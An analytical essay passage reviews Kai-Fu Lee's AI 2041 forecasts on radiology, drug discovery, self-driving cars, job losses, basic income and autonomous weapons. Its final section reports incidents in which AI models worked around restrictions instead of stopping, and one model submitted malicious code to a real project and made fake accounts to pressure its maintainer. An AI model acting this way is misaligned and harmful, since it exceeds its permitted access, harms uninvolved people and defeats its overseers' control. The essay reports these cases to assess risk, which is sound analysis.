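The book predicts that AI will take over most of radiologists' jobs by 2041. AI reached radiology early, in the piecemeal form Lee had expected for general practice, with separate products for strokes, lung nodules or broken bones. In the magazine *Works in Progress*, Deena Mousa (2025) counted more than 700 radiology models cleared by the US regulator, about three quarters of all medical AI devices. Yet American radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training posts in 2025, vacancy rates were the highest ever, and average pay was $520,000, up 48 percent in ten years.

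Part of the explanation is that radiologists spend only about a third of their time reading images, and demand for scans keeps growing. Lee himself had noticed other obstacles, saying that a hospital offered an algorithm to replace radiologists might worry about its liability and its budget (Parsons, *Twenty Years From Now*, 2021). At a conference that November, he described a treatment program that saves 5 percent of patients and kills 3 percent who would have lived under human care. He said an AI developer might call that progress, but a doctor bound by the Hippocratic oath could not (Mind Matters, *COSM 2021*, 2021). His forecast for radiologists extends another fifteen years, but so far their employment has grown.

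Drug discovery, which Lee placed in the first wave along with radiology, shows how long medical testing takes. In a talk for the How To Academy posted in December 2021, he said AI could make researchers three to four times faster at finding drugs, at perhaps a tenth of the cost. His example was a lung fibrosis drug from Insilico Medicine, a company he had invested in. In June 2025 Insilico published a trial of the drug in 71 patients. Over twelve weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. The result was promising, but the drug still needed larger trials three and a half years after the talk.

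### Levels 4 and 5

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5. A Level 4 car drives itself and handles its own failures without human help, but only under set conditions, such as certain weather and mapped streets in certain cities. A Level 5 car can go anywhere a human driver could, so it needs no steering wheel. Adding cities to a Level 4 service does not by itself produce Level 5, because the roads and situations left to cover are the rarest and hardest.

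According to Principus' notes on "The Holy Driver", Level 5 autonomy would be in experimental use around 2030 and could be deployed by 2040. Lee was less definite in conversation. He told Flannery in October 2021 that cars without steering wheels were "at least 10, if not 15, years away". In the How To Academy talk, he said they were about twenty years away, perhaps longer.

His reason was that no self-driving car has enough recordings of babies and puppies crossing the road to learn the difference. He said developers should therefore begin with easy settings and work up. Buses on fixed routes and motorways would come first. Robotaxis, and the laws and public trust they needed, would have to wait until roughly the second decade. He also believed "firmly" that self-driving cars would require changes to roads and cities, such as keeping pedestrians apart from traffic and having roads send signals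 to cars.

Much of this sequence was already too slow when he gave it. Waymo, Google's sister company, had opened a driverless robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), it now gives more than half a million rides a week. It runs on city streets that nobody rebuilt for it. It also left motorways until last, offering the public rides on them only in November 2025, because mistakes at high speed are more dangerous.

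Chen's plot has aged better in its use of remote workers overseas. *The Holy Driver When Virtual Meets Reality* introduces Chamal, a young Sri Lankan gamer who joins a mysterious Chinese project and begins to suspect that his driving game is real. Waymo told the US Senate in February 2026 that some of the people who give its cars remote guidance work in the Philippines. They respond when a car requests help, but the software does the driving.

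### Waymo's safety record

Lee predicted that autonomous cars would "eventually" prevent 90 percent of traffic deaths, but gave no date. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have. An earlier report that Waymo commissioned from the insurer Swiss Re found 92 percent fewer claims for bodily injury (Fortune, 2025). The two percentages measure different things, because claims depend on who was liable, while the crash figure includes collisions that other drivers caused.

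Neither measures deaths. American drivers have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so 270 million miles of average driving would bring about three. A fleet 90 percent safer should have 0.3, and chance alone could hide the difference. The injury data make Lee's figure plausible for each mile that a machine drives, but the national total also depends on the share of miles that machines drive. If they drove a tenth of all miles at a tenth of the death rate, deaths would fall by only 9 percent.

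That share is still tiny, since Americans drive over three trillion miles a year, more than ten thousand times Waymo's total to date. The World Economic Forum (2025) expects large robotaxi fleets in 40 to 80 cities by 2035, but thinks only about 4 percent of new personal cars sold that year will have Level 4 features.

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways. Several of its cars had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and suspended driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. A police roadblock is the sort of rare event Lee had in mind with his examples of babies and puppies. His proposed roads that communicate with cars would also have helped here, since a closed lane could have signalled the cars to stay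 out.

### Physical testing and regulation

Lee predicted how quickly institutions would let AI act more accurately than he predicted what the software would be able to do. People can use video generators without anyone's approval, and his deepfake forecast came true many years early. AI for general diagnosis also arrived early and by a route he had not foreseen, but clinics first used it to advise human staff, as he had predicted. His dates for Level 5 driverless cars are still reasonable.

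The most likely reason is that some kinds of evidence take a fixed amount of time to collect. A twelve-week drug trial takes twelve weeks no matter how good the model that designed the drug is, and a company has to drive its cars for hundreds of millions of miles to show that they rarely kill people. Lee had spent years bringing products to market and had allowed for regulation in his technology map, so he knew these delays well.

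Some of Lee's success may come from choosing distant dates. It is too early for his forecast of Level 5 autonomy by 2040 to have proved too optimistic, and he was too pessimistic about the parts of driving that could be tested early, which were robotaxis and the need for special roads. Still, California could take Waymo off its freeways in a day, while no authority has similar power over a diffusion model that people have already downloaded.

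## Jobs and the dangers of AI

Lee expected office workers to lose their jobs to AI sooner than taxi drivers, because few employers need a regulator's permission to replace a clerk with software. *AI 2041* calls the coming economic upheaval "the central issue of our time". The book also takes other dangers of AI seriously, but blames them on the people who use the technology.

### Routine work in "The Job Savior"

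"The Job Savior" is set in an America where so many people have lost their jobs to automation that finding them new careers has become an industry. The country has already tried universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional government payment to every citizen. A passage that readers quoted on Goodreads describes mass layoffs, a high suicide rate and a "Great Debate" in 2028 over whether to abolish the payments.

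In an adaptation of the chapter's commentary, Lee and Chen (2021) explain why AI will displace routine work first. A human loan underwriter looks at a handful of facts about an applicant, while an AI can weigh thousands in milliseconds. They name three abilities that AI lacks and will probably still struggle with in 2041. Creativity, as they define it, includes strategic planning, choosing one's own goals and using common sense. Empathy means making another person feel understood. Dexterity covers delicate handwork and moving through unfamiliar places.

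Creativity and contact with people divide jobs into four groups:

| | Little contact with people | Much contact with people |
|---|---|---|
| **Routine** | AI takes the whole job, as with telemarketers and insurance adjusters | AI and people share the job; a teacher leaves the grading to AI and mentors the students |
| **Creative** | AI tools make people more productive, as in drug research | People do best, as in executive jobs that depend on strategy |

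The forecasts about dexterity are less consistent. Lee and Chen expected robots to replace warehouse pickers long before 2041, and many builders to lose work to prefabricated parts. In both cases, the employer rearranges the workplace to suit the machine. But in his excerpt for TIME, Lee also said robots would do almost all household chores within twenty years, even though a family's kitchen is the kind of disorderly place he said AI can't deal with.

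Parsons reports a timetable that Lee gave at the Computer History Museum in October 2021. Lee expected job losses to peak in five to fifteen years, between 2026 and 2036. Unemployment would take 20 to 25 years to level off, and many of the more interesting new jobs would take 30 to 40 years to appear. He said he knew of many businesses working to replace people, and that this was the main selling point of 80 percent of the AI companies that his own firm, Sinovation Ventures, invested in.

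### Where the 40 percent came from

Lee's best-known job forecasts predate the book. In 2017 he told CNBC that AI would probably replace 50 percent of human jobs, and he later said this would happen within ten years (Ma, 2024, *Top VC Kai-Fu Lee says his prediction that AI will displace 50%*). He said in another CNBC interview that white-collar jobs would go first because software alone could do them (Futurism, *Former Google China President Says AI Will Take Over Jobs Sooner*).

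Lee also made a weaker claim, about tasks. He told a conference that AI could do half of current job tasks in ten to fifteen years, according to MIT IDE's *The Full Impact of AI May Still Be Unclear*. He also referred to half of "our job tasks" in *Tech Companies Should Stop Pretending A.I. Won't Destroy Jobs*.

The 40 percent figure comes from *AI Superpowers* (2018), where it was the low end of a range. Strategic Finance's *A New AI Social Contract* quotes the book's prediction that within fifteen years AI would "technically be able to replace around 40-50% of jobs in the U.S." Sinovation Ventures' *A Global AI Expert Identifies the Skills You Need to Thrive* notes Lee's caveat that AI might be able to replace half of all jobs without actually doing so.

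In January 2019 Lee said on the American television programme *60 Minutes* that automation would displace about 40 percent of the world's jobs within fifteen years. His earlier forecast had given a range for the United States. When the interviewer pressed him, he said that the jobs would be "displaceable", according to WDEF's *Expert says AI will displace 40% of world's jobs*. Reisinger (2019), in *A.I. Expert Says Automation Could Replace 40% of Jobs in 15 Years*, omitted that word and wrote that robots would replace the jobs.

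In March 2024, with three years left before the 50 percent forecast came due, Lee called it "uncannily accurate", Ma reports. He said this because generative AI had convinced everyone that he was right about the pace of change, but people's agreement with him doesn't show what has happened to employment.

On 2 December 2026 Lee said that 40 percent would now be "a very conservative estimate", because language models and agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had improved faster than he predicted. The same progress shortened his list of safe jobs. In 2021 he had told people to retrain for strategy and creative work because AI could not do them. *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that he now thought analysis, brainstorming and strategy were most at risk, along with much of the work of carrying out plans.

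### From tasks to jobs

Even with a perfect forecast of what AI can do, we could not tell how many jobs will go. Suppose AI takes over a share *s* of the work in some service at no cost, wages are the only expense, and competition makes firms pass the whole saving on to customers. The price falls to 1 − *s* times its old level. If demand has elasticity *e*, meaning that a 1 percent fall in price raises sales by about *e* percent, then sales grow by a factor of (1 − *s*)^(−*e*). Each sale needs only 1 − *s* times as much labour, so employment becomes (1 − *s*)^(1 − *e*) times its old level.

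With half the work automated, employment falls by 29 percent if *e* is 0.5, stays the same if *e* is 1, and rises by 41 percent if *e* is 1.5. Radiology, where AI reads scans but the demand for scans keeps growing, has so far added jobs. The formula doesn't apply when AI does the whole job, as with Lee's telemarketers, because extra customers then create no work for people. Lee's way of counting works better as automation becomes more complete.

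In December, Ganglani compared Lee's figure with a McKinsey forecast for the United States. McKinsey expects about 36 million jobs to disappear by 2035 and about 41 million new ones to appear. The lost jobs equal a little over a fifth of current American employment, about half of Lee's 40 percent. But about 11 million people may have to change occupation, and McKinsey thinks only one in seven displaced workers will have a smooth path to a new job.

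### The employment studies of 2026

Three studies from 2026 looked directly for job losses by comparing work more exposed to AI with work less exposed to it.

The largest effect was reported in the United States, where Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, of Stanford, found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. Their first study, a year earlier, used payroll records from the company ADP and found a gap of 13 percent. The 2026 paper's title nevertheless begins "No Widespread Displacement", and the group affected is roughly estimated to be a small part of the workforce. Workers of that age make up about one in thirteen employed Americans, so even if half of them had highly exposed jobs, a 19 percent shortfall would amount to less than 1 percent of national employment.

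In October the Banque de France published *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*. It found that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but it found no discernible fall in total employment. These findings are compatible because a firm that hires fewer young people can keep the same headcount if fewer of its staff leave or if it hires older people instead. Hiring figures therefore reveal a change sooner than headcounts do, but they also overstate the damage so far.

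Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Young Canadians were getting fewer jobs both in occupations exposed to AI and in those with little exposure. A weak labour market would produce that pattern even without AI. The American and French results are harder to explain by a weak labour market, because they measure the difference between the two kinds of work. Something else that hit exposed industries after 2022 could still account for part of that difference.

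Lee seems to have predicted the order of events better than the numbers. He expected AI to displace routine entry-level jobs first, department by department, and the American and French studies find an effect among young workers. 2026 is also only the first year of his peak period. But for the 2017 forecast to come true, half the world's jobs would have to disappear within about a year, so it is almost certainly wrong. The 40 percent forecast runs until 2034. If Lee meant "displaceable", employment figures can't confirm or refute it.

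### Basic income and the three Rs

Lee objects to UBI because money replaces only part of what people get from a job. In IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, he said that if people received only a government payment, some would happily retire early and some would retrain. He predicted that many of those who retrained would learn the wrong trade and lose their jobs again, and that a large number of people would become depressed. In his 2018 essay, he more bluntly called UBI a convenient way for those who profit from AI "to sit back and do nothing".

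*AI 2041* proposes three Rs instead:

- **Relearn.** Governments and employers warn people in threatened jobs early and pay for them to train in skills that AI lacks.
- **Recalibrate.** Employers redesign jobs so that AI does the routine part. Doctors, for example, rely on AI for the diagnosis and spend more time with the patient.
- **Renaissance.** People freed from routine work take up art, science and teaching, with AI as a tool.

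*AI Superpowers* discussed a different set of three Rs, common in Silicon Valley: reduce working hours, retrain workers and redistribute wealth. Lee thought these "technical fixes" were not enough and suggested a government salary for people who do care work, community service or study. By December 2026 he had returned to redistribution, proposing that governments tax the wealth AI creates and pass the revenue on to displaced workers. He admitted that poor countries would probably have no AI tycoons to tax.

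Relearning has the weakest foundation, because it works only if AI still can't do the new work once people have trained for it. Lee warned at the Computer History Museum in 2021 that people might learn less routine jobs only for AI to replace them again. That is more likely now that he counts strategy among the work at risk.

Care work may be safer. Lee described a care-home robot that could call for help, play entertainment and order goods. The elderly residents mostly used its customer service feature, because they wanted someone to talk to. In 2024 he predicted that AI would be able to fake compassion but that people would not accept the fake for at least fifty years. That looks too long, given how many people already confide in chatbots, though someone who enjoys talking to a chatbot may still want a human nurse.

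### People who use AI "maliciously or carelessly"

Besides unemployment, *AI 2041* lists bias, security risks, deepfakes, loss of privacy and autonomous weapons as dangers of AI. It attributes these problems to people using AI "maliciously or carelessly" rather than to AI itself.

The book's main example of carelessness is giving an AI a narrow goal, such as the insurer's in "The Golden Elephant" or a social media company's pursuit of clicks. Lee told GZERO Media that he calls this a "misalignment of interest", because users want one thing and large internet companies want another. AI safety researchers usually use "misalignment" to mean that an AI pursues a goal its developers did not intend. In Lee's version, the AI does what its owner built it to do, and the conflict is between the owner and the public.

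If people cause the harm, it makes sense to give them better tools and rules. Lee said regulation was needed but new technology was the most effective remedy. In a summary of the book by Lee and Chen, he compares AI to electricity. Electricity could kill, but rather than outlaw it, people invented the circuit breaker.

Lee also hoped that federated learning would protect privacy. For example, each hospital could train a copy of a network on its own patients' records and send only the adjusted weights to a central computer, which would average them and return the improved network. No patient's record would leave the hospital. The method reduces how much data companies need to collect, although an attacker can sometimes reconstruct parts of the data from the weights.

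The history of electrical safety supports Lee's argument less than he suggests. An ordinary household breaker trips at 15 amps or more, to stop wires from overheating, but less than a tenth of an amp can stop a heart. Protection from electrocution comes mainly from a different device, which cuts the power when current leaks out of the circuit. This remedy is technical, but electrical codes helped spread it by requiring it in many parts of new homes. A breaker also works because the danger is a current that a simple device can measure, and because hardly anyone gains by disabling it, whereas a social media company gains from addictive recommendations. Lee recognized this and suggested that watchdogs publish scores for how responsibly each company behaves.

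### Superintelligence and the 2023 warnings

In his introduction, Lee mentions predictions of an "AI-driven apocalypse" and calls such views "usually speculative or exaggerated". He argued, as he did against AGI, that too many breakthroughs were still missing. He had been firmer in 2017. Language Log's *The Real Threat of AI* quotes a newspaper article in which he said that AI surpassing or controlling humans might not be an issue "for hundreds of years".

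Lee has since softened his view of existential risk. In their 2023 foreword, he and Chen quote the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They don't dispute it, though they reject a moratorium as unenforceable. In February 2024 Lee told the Economic Club of New York that existential threats were among the "legitimate problems", then moved on to business without saying what should be done about them.

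### "Quantum Genocide" and autonomous weapons

The book does treat one threat to humanity, AI-guided weapons, as very serious. In Lee and Chen's summary of "Quantum Genocide", a rogue quantum computer scientist in Munich seeks revenge with drones that hunt down business leaders and other prominent people.

*The Third Revolution in Warfare* (Lee, 2021), an article adapted from the book, defines full autonomy as searching for a person, deciding to attack and killing, all without human involvement. Lee estimated that a skilled hobbyist could build a killer drone for less than $1,000, so a swarm of 10,000 would cost $10 million. Nuclear deterrence works because the victim knows whom to strike back at, but a drone attack may be untraceable. Lee therefore thought deterrence would fail, and he feared "a race toward oblivion".

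Lee's claim that "one such drone" nearly killed Venezuela's president in 2018 is misleading as an example of an autonomous weapon, because people flew the drones by remote control. The war in Ukraine has since supported his point about price, with both armies using cheap drones in enormous numbers. People still steer most of them, though some can lock on to a target and fly the last stretch without a pilot.

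Autonomous weapons are a clear example of malice as Lee describes it, but his preferred remedy suits them badly because an attacker has every reason to remove a safety device. Lee considered three other approaches and found problems with each. Requiring a human to approve each killing gives up the speed that makes the weapons attractive. The United States, Britain and Russia opposed a ban. Regulation needs a definition of an autonomous weapon and a way to detect violations. In his October 2021 talk, Lee suggested legislation and built-in hardware that detects misuse, but feared that only a catastrophe would make governments act.

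Governments have begun to act without one. At a UN conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, they agreed to start developing international rules after thirteen years of discussion, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to write a text, and nobody has decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Lee had named both countries as obstacles, and his pessimism about diplomacy was reasonable.

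### Unauthorized actions by AI models

Lee's account of risk applies less well to harm that no user intended. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

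That same month, the UK AI Security Institute described a more serious case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. During a security test in July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. It then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, even though it frequently said such an attack would be harmful when the institute asked separately.

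Nobody at either organization was malicious. Both could be called careless, since they gave the models internet access, and the institute had also switched off safeguards against hacking. But if every failure counts as human carelessness, Lee's claim can never be wrong, and it doesn't help identify where the danger comes from. Lee also thought AI was dangerous partly because it lacked the common sense to see the consequences of its actions. The July model could often identify the harm when asked and attacked anyway, so better understanding alone would not have prevented the attack.

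There is still a good case for Lee's view, because his warning about narrow goals anticipates part of the problem. A system trained to complete tasks may treat a restriction as one more obstacle, much as a recommendation system takes no account of the user's sleep. But Lee did not foresee how many ways a general model would have to reach a goal. A recommendation system can only choose the next video, while an agent with internet access can write code, open accounts and send messages.

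Most recorded harm from AI still involves people misusing it. Incident databases rely heavily on news reports and can't give an exact share, but the 2026 cases did little damage compared with the $25 million that fraudsters took from Arup with deepfakes. Anthropic's response, cutting off internet access, was close to Lee's circuit breaker because it limits the harm whatever the cause of the behaviour.

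In December 2026 Lee called AI's inability to be accountable for what it does "a fatal flaw". He therefore wanted a human to direct the AI on every consequential task and answer for the results. In the same interview he imagined a company adding 10,000 AI workers. One person could take the blame for all of them but check only a tiny part of their work.
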